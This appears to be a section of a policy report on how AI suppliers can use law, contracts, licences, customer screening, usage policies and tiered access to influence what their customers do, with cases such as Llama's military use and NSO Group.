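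In February 2026 the European Union also replaced the duty to terminate a business relationship with one of temporary suspension, as JD Supra's *Simplification of EU Sustainability Legislation* describes. If other measures fail, a company must now stop making new deals with the partner, suspend the activity concerned where the contract's governing law allows it, and adopt a stronger action plan if the plan has a reasonable chance of success. The company may still terminate if its contract permits.

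The amended text treats suspension as a source of leverage. The company keeps working with the supplier during the suspension and should lift the suspension once the supplier has dealt with the harm. Before suspending, the company must compare the harm that suspension would cause with the harm it is trying to stop, and it need not suspend if the harm from suspension would be manifestly worse. The company faces no penalty merely for staying with the supplier, as long as the action plan can reasonably be expected to succeed. These rules are close to Principle 19, but they will apply only from 26 July 2029, and only to suppliers and distributors.

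Member states will have to set the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Union dropped its plan for common rules on civil liability, so victims will have to sue under national law.

### EU liability for defective AI products

Product liability may affect labs sooner. Poland Insight's *EU Product Liability Rules Overhauled* explains that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive, which expands which companies may have to pay for damage from unsafe goods. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective model makes a talking toy dangerous and a child is injured, the family may be able to claim from the lab as well as the toy maker. They would have to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but not that either company knew of the danger.

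### When a US service provider is liable for its users

US courts have made it hard to hold a service provider liable for what its users do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to a terrorist attack. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that Islamic State used their platforms, but they had treated it like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. The Court left room for claims against a provider that helps a wrongdoer in some unusual way, or that sells a terrorist group something especially dangerous.

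On 25 March 2026, the Court went further on copyright in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Over about two years, a company working for Sony had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of suspected piracy by its subscribers, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A lower court had held Cox liable because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright, and a jury had awarded $1 billion.

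The Supreme Court reversed. A provider is liable for its users' infringement only if the provider intended that infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that plaintiffs can show intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but cautioned that the majority may have limited liability too much.

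The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks the *Cox* ruling may have implications for generative AI. But an AI lab has a weaker case than Cox, because the lab's own model generates the text or image, while Cox carried data between its subscribers and other people's computers. A court might therefore treat the lab as the infringer, in which case *Cox* would not help it. The ruling also interprets only copyright law, so it does not settle claims over fraud or injury.

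The US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) closed off a different kind of claim. The plaintiffs alleged that China's government persecuted them for their religious beliefs and that Cisco enabled this by developing surveillance technology to identify and catch them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law, and one also relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act.

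FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports that on 23 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that judges may not create new grounds for suing under the older statute, and eight to one that the torture law does not cover aiding and abetting. The Court did not need to decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. An AI company that sells to an abusive foreign government now faces little legal risk under these two laws, though Congress could change them.

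Ordinary injury law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide go ahead against Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used, and against Google. The claims the judge allowed included one against Google as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a technology supplier was liable for its partner's chatbot.

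### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, roughly the risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must state its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

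New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach and applies from 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal reporting time to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires a lab to verify who its customers are, monitor them or cut them off. But if a lab promises such checks in its published framework, California can penalise it for breaking the promise. This gives labs a reason to describe their customer checks vaguely or leave them out of the framework. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify some customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

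### How the law rewards looking or not looking

If liability depends on what a supplier knows, the supplier may prefer not to find out. Under EU export rules, for example, an exporter must notify the authorities if its own due diligence shows that a buyer intends to use unlisted surveillance technology for repression or serious human rights abuses. Read literally, the rules don't require an exporter to notify anyone if it never checks.

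The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's content, including cloud providers, from liability unless they know about illegal content and fail to act quickly. The Act partly avoids rewarding ignorance, because a precise complaint can count as knowledge and a host doesn't lose its protection merely by searching for illegal content in good faith. If a woman sends a cloud provider the address of a fake nude picture of herself, for example, the provider can't easily claim it didn't know. But if nobody complains, a host can still remain ignorant, because the Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

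After *Cox*, a US provider can read piracy complaints without becoming liable simply because it knows about them, but it also has less reason to act on them. The law firm McCarter & English expects it to be even harder to argue that a platform must enforce its terms because it is on notice. Still, Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the copyright safe harbour's rules, which include a policy of terminating repeat infringers, for extra protection.

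The due diligence directive gives companies a better reason to look for harms. They must deal with harms they should have identified as well as those they did, so a company that did not look cannot plead ignorance. A company that searched properly and still missed a harm faces no penalty. A similar rule about customers would deny AI suppliers the same excuse. For now, the nearest equivalent in the AI Act is the ban on sexual deepfakes, which covers only one kind of harm.

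| Duty | Holder | Trigger | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform downstream providers (AI Act, Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model, with an open-source exemption | Putting the model on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents (Article 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Same |
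| Help a customer that becomes a high-risk provider (Article 25) | Original provider of the system | Customer's change to the system or its purpose; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Same; the lower figure for smaller firms |
| Prevent sexual deepfakes and child abuse material (Article 5) | Provider of an AI system | Such output is foreseeable and reproducible; since 2 December 2026 | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
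| Due diligence on suppliers and distributors, but not on customers' use | Very large companies | Size thresholds; from July 2029 | 3% of worldwide turnover; damages under national law |
| Compensate for defective products (EU) | Maker of the product or a component | Defect causes damage; products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Compensation |
| Avoid contributing to users' copyright infringement (US) | Service provider | Inducing infringement or tailoring the service to it | Damages |
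| Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents (SB 53) | Large frontier developer | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| Similar duties (RAISE Act) | Large frontier developer | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

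## Estimating how much leverage there is

Few laws require an AI supplier to deal with its customers' conduct, so a supplier that wants a customer to change usually has to rely on its own leverage. It should estimate that leverage before it demands anything, because a wrong estimate may lead it to make a threat the customer ignores or to do nothing when a phone call would have been enough.

### Where leverage comes from

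Leverage depends much on how badly the customer needs the service. A lab can look at what share of the customer's AI work runs on its models, but volume alone can mislead. A law firm that drafts thousands of emails with a model might hardly notice losing it, while a clinic that uses it for a few scans a day might have to cancel appointments.

The cost and time of switching matter just as much. A customer whose software already connects to several models can change supplier in minutes, but one that has trained a model further on its own data, or had a regulator approve it, may need months. FoloToy was selling its talking bear again within weeks after OpenAI suspended the company, possibly using another company's model. A long notice period also weakens a threat, because the customer can use it to switch. OpenAI proposed to give Cursor about eleven weeks' notice.

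The supplier also needs the technical ability to withdraw the service and the contractual right to do so, and it may have only one. A cloud provider might be able to disable an account in seconds but have promised 90 days' notice. The developer of a downloadable model might have a clear right to end the licence but no way to stop customers from running the model.

The risk to a customer's reputation gives a supplier leverage over customers that depend on public trust, such as toy makers and banks, but little over a fraud ring. A supplier with little leverage may know others who have more, such as the customer's regulator, its investors or the company that runs the app store carrying its product.

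Shift sorts leverage into five types, each of which has uses in AI:

- Traditional commercial leverage relies on routine tools such as contracts, audits, bidding criteria and incentives. A lab could offer a lower price to customers that pass a safety test.
- Broader business leverage is what a company can do alone but does not usually do in a commercial relationship, such as training the other party's staff. It also includes speaking with one voice, since a threat from the safety team carries little weight if the sales team is offering a discount.
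- Leverage with business partners comes from acting together with other companies, for example by setting shared requirements.
- Bilateral engagement means approaching other bodies separately, such as a government agency or a charity that has evidence of the harm.
- Multistakeholder collaboration brings companies, governments and civil society groups into one joint effort.

Leverage also varies over time. Shift advises companies to look for "moments of traction", such as contract negotiations, licence renewals, maintenance and complaint investigations. For a lab, a customer's request for early access to a new model or a higher usage limit would be another.

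A supplier can look for others who can act by identifying control points. The OECD thinks these may include very large online platforms, chip makers and model developers. It suggests finding them through contract terms that require partners to identify them, confidential systems for sharing information about suppliers, or industry-wide schemes. A lab with no leverage over an "undressing" app might find that the app depends on one cloud host and two app stores. But a control point's leverage helps only if the company is willing to use it, and competition law limits what companies may agree among themselves.

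### When a threat is strong enough

A simple inequality can illustrate how these factors combine. Suppose a customer cares only about money and is deciding whether to give up a harmful practice. A threat to cut it off changes its conduct when

p × L > G

where p is the customer's estimate of the probability that the supplier will act, L is what the customer would lose if cut off, and G is what it gains from the harmful practice.

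Suppose the debt collector that sends people false threats of arrest buys access to the model directly from the lab. The false threats bring in an extra $250,000, so G is $250,000. If the lab cut it off, the collector would lose two months of business at $200,000 a month and spend another $200,000 rebuilding its system on a different model, so L is $600,000. The lab has sent warnings before without acting on them, and the collector puts p at 0.3. Its expected loss is then $180,000, which is less than its gain, so it keeps sending the threats.

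| Change | p | L | p × L | G | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | $600,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 | No |
| The lab makes its threat more credible | 0.6 | $600,000 | $360,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Other suppliers refuse to serve the collector too | 0.3 | $2,000,000 | $600,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| The lab helps the collector earn $100,000 of the gain lawfully | 0.3 | $600,000 | $180,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

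With L at $600,000, the threat works once p exceeds about 0.42. The lab can raise p by setting a date, putting someone with authority in charge, and carrying out its threats in other cases. But a customer that provides a tenth of the lab's revenue may assume the lab is bluffing. The last row of the table shows that a supplier can also succeed by making the harmful practice less worthwhile, without threatening anything more.

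The supplier has to guess all three numbers. If L could be anywhere from $400,000 to $900,000, the probability needed ranges from 0.63 down to 0.28. The supplier would be unwise to rely on the threat alone when the answer changes within the plausible range.

The model's p combines two probabilities: the chance that the supplier discovers the practice and the chance that it then acts. If these are 50% and 60%, p is 0.3, so better monitoring may help as much as a firmer policy. The model also leaves out timing, although the customer gains now and may discount a later loss. Nor does it allow for the possibility that the customer might hide the practice instead of stopping or continuing openly.

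Money may not be the main consideration either. An army or a police force may value a practice more than any amount of money a supplier could make it lose. Within a company, an engineer or a director may already want to stop the practice and need only a good argument. Shift suggests that persuasion may change behaviour more often than obligation does. It cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who observed that people like to honour their commitments and tend to do what they see others doing. A toy maker that has publicly promised to protect children might therefore respond to a reminder of that promise before anyone mentions suspension.

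The inequality's largest omission is that it doesn't include the harm to the people affected or the harm a cutoff might do to the customer's own users. It can help a supplier predict whether a threat will work, but not decide whether the harm is serious enough to act on.

### What a supplier can change after delivery

How a supplier chooses to deliver a model partly determines how much leverage it will have later. Shift's *Business relationships with limited influence to address risk to people* warns that companies may routinely structure relationships in ways that limit their leverage. One example is a bank that joins a syndicated loan and relies on another party's human rights checks. A lab is in a similar position if it sells through a middleman and leaves all the checks to the middleman.

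The table compares five common routes. Contracts differ, so it shows what is typical rather than what is true of every sale.

| Route | What the lab can still change | What the lab can withdraw | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app or programming interface | Model version, filters, features and usage limits, even for a single account | The account, at once | A banned customer may return under another name |
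| Cloud marketplace | New versions and safeguards trained into the model | The listing; a single customer's access with the cloud provider's help | The cloud provider controls the customer's account |
| Reseller | Filters and limits on all the reseller's traffic, if the lab hosts the model | The reseller's access; a single customer's only with the reseller's help | A cutoff may hit many harmless customers |
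| Isolated government network | Whatever the customer agrees to install | Future updates, support staff and new models | The installed model may keep running |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing in existing copies | Future versions, permission to use the model, and services the lab hosts | Copies keep working without the lab |

A marketplace or reseller puts a second company between the lab and the customer. This slows the lab down, but both companies can act, and the middleman may know the customer better than the lab does. The middleman's contract with the lab determines whether it has to help.

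A lab can't remotely turn off a model running on an isolated network, the kind governments use for secret work. Its leverage therefore grows with the customer's need for upgrades. A government has much more reason to keep its promises if it wants next year's model than if it is content with the installed version. A lab could ask for a licence key that expires unless the lab renews it, though a military buyer may well refuse to depend on one.

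The same model can reach users by several routes, under different terms. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posting as Dawid_M asked what rules applied to Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. Someone replied that Google's service terms and Prohibited Use Policy applied because the developer was using the model through Google's interface. Anyone who downloads Gemma 4 needs to follow only its much looser licence. Other hosts may add their own terms. NVIDIA, for example, offers a hosted Gemma model under both its trial service terms and a model licence. Google cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but a company that hosts one for others can close its customers' accounts.

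### Open-weight licences and their use restrictions

Traditional open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, but many AI developers have released their weights under licences with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses, such as harassment or disinformation. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are a common family of these. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* also forbid the uses listed in a separate policy, and people who pass on a modified model may add their own terms only if these do not conflict with Google's.

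*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Fewer than 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1% had behavioural-use clauses and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The researchers also ran a licence generator with 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones, which people used to create more than 300 licences in 14 months. Clauses on disinformation were among the most popular, and those on warfare and on injury or death were among the least. Developers clearly want such clauses, but McDuff and colleagues found tools for checking whether people obey them "severely lacking". Software that scans code can show that a program contains a model, but not what people do with it.

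Some developers have instead dropped use restrictions from their licences. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the new models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no behavioural-use clauses, and praised its "well-understood terms". Google thereby gave up a contractual right to act against people who misuse downloaded copies. How much leverage it lost depends on whether that right ever changed anyone's behaviour.

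Other licence terms target large companies. Meta requires a company to request a separate licence for Llama 4 if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Alibaba sets the threshold at 100 million for one of its Qwen models. These terms give model developers some commercial power over a few very large companies, which have lawyers and public reputations, but none over a small group running a scam.

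### What happens to the restrictions downstream

A model's licence can influence conduct only if its terms reach the people who use the model, and often they don't. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They classed 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project as violations of the model's licence. In most violations, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one. Only 0.4% of projects kept the AI licence's obligations.

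A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from training dataset to model to application. Applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept those licences in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, had such a licence, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence dropped it. The 4.2% figure is higher than the 2025 one, but the later study included only models that declared their training data, so the increase does not show that compliance improved.

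Both studies compared licence labels and did not measure misuse. A recipe app, for example, can drop a ban on surveillance without harming anyone. Many of the projects may also only fetch the model from Hugging Face, where users can still read its licence. The 35.5% figure also depends on the researchers' rules for which licences are compatible. It fell to 3.2% under rules from a European Commission tool that does not cover AI-specific terms. The studies do show that a developer cannot count on others to pass on its restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues found that in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, the project could have complied by choosing a different licence.

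Large AI companies are careless with licences as well. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations on Hugging Face, all with simple permissive licences. Only seven included both the licence text and the copyright notice that those licences require, and none of Google's 116 did.

Even when users know the terms, a developer may struggle to enforce them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that a licence for model weights depends on copyright, which probably does not cover weights because they are purely functional. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and some US courts will not enforce one that bans copying material that copyright does not protect. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no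 model developer had sought damages or a court order over such terms. People had openly breached image models' licences by making sexual images of others without consent, but the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued websites over it.

Henderson and Lemley do not want these terms to become easier to enforce. They think private restrictions discourage honest research and limit competition, and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to ban. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes is an example. California's AI Transparency Act instead uses licences. A covered developer must require licensees to keep the system's ability to mark AI-generated content, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. Revocation may put the user in breach, but it does not delete the user's copy.

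### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of an open-weight licence involved Meta's Llama. In a 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described building ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions, on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research academy, according to the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the army's use "unauthorized", but it had few ways to enforce the terms because the model was public.

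*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes another project like ChatBIT, in which researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. It reports that this raised the scores of their simulated jamming strategies by roughly 25 to 31%. Cheung concluded that Meta's licence restrictions were "paper tigers".

It is less clear how much the breach mattered. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. ChatBIT's makers had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta vice president called a drop in the ocean. Meta also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models. That may be right about the military balance, but it also means that Meta had almost no leverage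 (L in the inequality was close to zero). The researchers already had their copy and could have replaced it, so even a credible threat would not have worked.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, pointed out that the Chinese researchers had done much the same thing without permission. Meta was free to make exceptions to its own terms, but the ban now determined which armed forces had permission to use Llama, and it could stop only those unwilling to use it without permission.

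### Whether release ends leverage

Releasing a model's weights arguably ends the developer's leverage, because no one can recall the copies, users can train away the safeguards, and the developer usually can't see how they use the model. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that no reliable method existed to prevent harmful changes to openly released weights, though researchers were working on ways to make such changes harder. The OECD also warns that licence terms may be difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems.

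Supporters of openness reply that it provides other safeguards. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model without the developer's permission and publish flaws that the developer missed or hid. Security teams can run it on their own machines to defend their networks, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* advises companies to plan for this use as well as for the risks. A hospital with its own copy doesn't have to worry that a supplier will cut off its access by mistake or under political pressure.

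These benefits may outweigh the risks for some models, but they do not replace leverage over a particular wrongdoer. A researcher who finds a flaw in an open model can publish a fix, but a fraudster does not have to install it. On a hosted service, the lab can apply the fix for every user the same day.

A developer can keep some leverage after releasing a model's weights. Few people have the hardware to run the largest open models, so many rent access from hosting companies, and the developer can bargain with those companies. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its licence required hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. Willison (2026) reported that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Moonshot could use such agreements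 to demand that hosts act on misuse, though the revenue threshold suggests that its main concern was money. Smaller hosts and people who run their own copies do not have to sign.

Agreements like these also make it easier for governments to intervene. The newsletter Interconnected observes that US officials could restrict a Chinese model more easily if American hosts needed a contract with its developer than if they could download it for free without one, because officials could block the transaction or sanction the developer.

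A developer has the most control before it releases a model's weights. It can first offer the model through its own interface, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights later or not at all. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed mandatory staged release of this kind among its policy options. Waiting delays the benefits of openness, but the developer can still withhold the weights as long as no one has downloaded them.

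## Screening customers and setting terms

A supplier usually has the most leverage over a customer before they sign a contract. It can refuse the sale without notice, and nobody depends on the product yet. In the inequality p × L > G, p is close to 1 because refusing is easy. L may be small, though, because a toy maker that has built nothing can choose another lab. Once the toy runs on the lab's model, L grows, but p tends to fall, since a cutoff would cost the lab revenue and hurt the toy maker's customers. The lab can keep p high by settling in advance what it may ask, restrict and suspend.

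The OECD advises companies to build leverage into their contracts. Where local law conflicts with international standards, it suggests that they negotiate human rights commitments before deployment. But when several suppliers compete for one large buyer, the buyer may dictate the terms.

### Four steps before a sale

A lab can't investigate everyone who signs up, so it first has to flag the sales that could lead to severe harm. Warning signs include a product for small children, a police or military buyer, a reseller that won't name its customers, and a request to turn off safeguards. The OECD suggests a system of gates, in which riskier requests go to more senior staff. Nobody whose bonus depends on the sale should make the final decision. Microsoft has introduced new reviews before signing some contracts.

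The next step is a know-your-customer check, which verifies who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. A registration number and a company email address help establish identity. Ownership matters because a banned company can come back through a subsidiary. Purpose is the hardest to check. A debt collector might describe its plans as "customer communications", so the lab should ask for sample messages and look up complaints against the company. Cloud providers face the same questions about buyers of raw computing power.

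The lab then decides how much access to give each customer based on risk. It could give a new toy maker a model with a strict child-safety filter and a low usage limit, and raise the limit after the toy passes independent tests. The OECD also lists refusing particular users as an option when the risk of misuse is significant.

Finally, the lab writes its rights into the contract. The terms for OpenAI's security programme are unusually thorough. They appear in English on *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of OpenAI's application page. The customer guarantees that its application is true, and must report any material change and tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. OpenAI may demand more documents, add conditions, or suspend access without a refund. If a breach leads to claims from third parties, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the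 usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

These terms give OpenAI a lot of leverage but are one-sided. OpenAI can act "in its sole discretion", so an honest security firm could lose a tool halfway through a job and have little recourse. A fairer contract would require OpenAI to give reasons and offer a quick appeal, while still letting it suspend an account in an emergency.

### What usage policies forbid and require

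Most customers never negotiate a contract, so the supplier's usage policy sets their limits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids, among many other things, abusive debt collection, tools for making intimate images of people without their consent, and decisions about whom to arrest or sentence. The rules cover uses rather than industries, so a police force may use the model for legal research but not to choose suspects.

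Anthropic imposes extra duties on customers in eleven sensitive areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it and must have the power to change it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. A company that ranks job applicants with Anthropic's models must already do this, well before the EU's main duties for such systems apply. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, limited the extra duties to outputs that reach consumers, but the current policy also covers an employer's assessment of its own staff.

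If the model controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and the equipment's safety limits must work independently of the model. Anthropic waives human review for a few decisions that are entirely in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

Other suppliers have similar rules with different emphases. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 required human review of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, and Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 required human supervision of automated decisions that could damage people's rights. Amazon Web Services' 2021 policy for its whole cloud is much shorter. It forbids illegal, violent and abusive uses, and leaves duties in sensitive fields to a separate policy for AI services. A shorter list makes some sense for a company that rents out servers, because it knows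 less about what its customers run on them.

Anthropic's policy also applies to customers who get access through clouds and resellers, and to the end users of products built on its models. Someone using a bank's chatbot, for example, may never have heard of Anthropic. A flow-down clause addresses this by requiring the bank to bind its own customers to the same rules. Amazon's cloud policy instead forbids customers to let others use the service for banned purposes, so the bank would be answerable for its users whatever its own terms said. Software projects rarely pass on the conditions of open-weight licences, so a supplier that relies on flow-down should ask to see the customer's terms.

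Governments can often get exceptions to usage restrictions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. OpenAI's 2025 policies allowed national security uses that the company had approved, and Google reserved the right to make exceptions when the public benefit outweighed the harm. These provisions are reasonable in principle, since a public health agency may need to study dangerous material. But they mean that outsiders can't tell from a published policy what a particular government may do.

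### Tiered access to security models

Security work is difficult to regulate with a list of forbidden uses, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. For example, a company testing its own network and a thief trying to break into it both need to know whether a flaw would let someone in. Labs have responded with tiered access, in which verified users get the same model, or a more capable one, with fewer refusals.

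In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it initially limited access to a very small group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to secure important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

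*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. By then, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

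Restricting access mainly disadvantaged defenders outside the group. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that labs now help decide which defenders can use the best technology. The model's scarcity also gave Anthropic unusual leverage at first, because a partner that rejected its conditions could not get an equivalent model elsewhere.

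In October Anthropic opened applications for three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what applicants need. OpenAI had taken a broader approach since the spring. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described it as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers.

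| Tier | Who can apply | What the lab checks | Main costs to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, type of security work, account security | Data retention; about two days' wait |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Also evidence of testing experience, stricter security, and confirmation of staff background checks | Limit of 75 users; two weeks' wait or more |
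| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Also their authority to test such systems, in a joint review with the US government | Limit of 25 users; no target date for a decision |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity, intended use, account security | Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Closed to individual applicants |

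The requirements are hardest on small and new businesses. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Anthropic's middle tier only if it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Once approved, it may use its access only on its own systems until Anthropic separately approves each service it offers to clients. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell access or build it into products for customers, and sends companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. These rules stop vetted companies from passing access to unvetted ones, but they also restrict client work, which is most of what many security firms do.

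Independent researchers lose the most from OpenAI's division between Blue and Red access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The test covered only the most sensitive tasks, so it understates Blue's usefulness for everyday defence, but an individual who does the sensitive tasks lawfully gains almost nothing from being vetted.

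Screening also reduces customers' privacy. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. This is a problem for customers that rely on zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps no record of prompts and outputs, though some of them have exemptions. Vetting can also go wrong, as when an error at OpenAI forced some users to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

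### Anthropic's rule on ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in unsupported regions, such as China, to companies that operate elsewhere but are controlled from those regions. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies with headquarters in those regions. Anthropic argued that governments in these regions can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever the companies operate.

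Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 48% of the software firm, just under the threshold, but it still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for calculating indirect ownership. However, the rule also has broader wording about ownership structures that subject a company to control, which would probably cover this firm.

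The rule applies to access through cloud services as well as direct sales, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the company expected to lose some business to competitors.

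Such a rule is easier to enforce than a judgment about each customer's intentions, and harder to evade by misdescribing a product. It also excludes harmless businesses. The Singapore firm, for example, might make software for dentists. The rule keeps Anthropic's models away from some possible misuse but creates little leverage, because a banned company can't regain access by changing its behavior or promising to.

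### NSO Group and the limits of vetting

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, shows how vetting by the seller can fail. It said it sold only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. In 2019 it adopted a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles, and it promised to review each buyer's human rights record and investigate credible reports of misuse. Its contracts limited what customers could do with Pegasus.

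In its first transparency report, in June 2021, NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries. It said it had turned down more than $300 million in sales after human rights reviews and had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, at a cost of over $100 million. It later reported suspending or terminating six customers in 2022 and 2023. NSO did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check whether it had dropped the worst offenders.

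Weeks after the 2021 report, Amnesty International and a group of news organisations led by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories published the Pegasus Project. Amnesty's technical team examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list and found signs of Pegasus infection or attempted infection on 37 of them. Journalists and human rights activists were among the targets. NSO denied any connection to the list. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to NSO after concluding that the company had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials.

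WhatsApp also sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. A US federal judge found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract in December 2024, and a jury awarded about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the punitive part from $167 million to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The case was about NSO's own use of WhatsApp's systems, so the court did not rule on whether NSO vetted its customers adequately.

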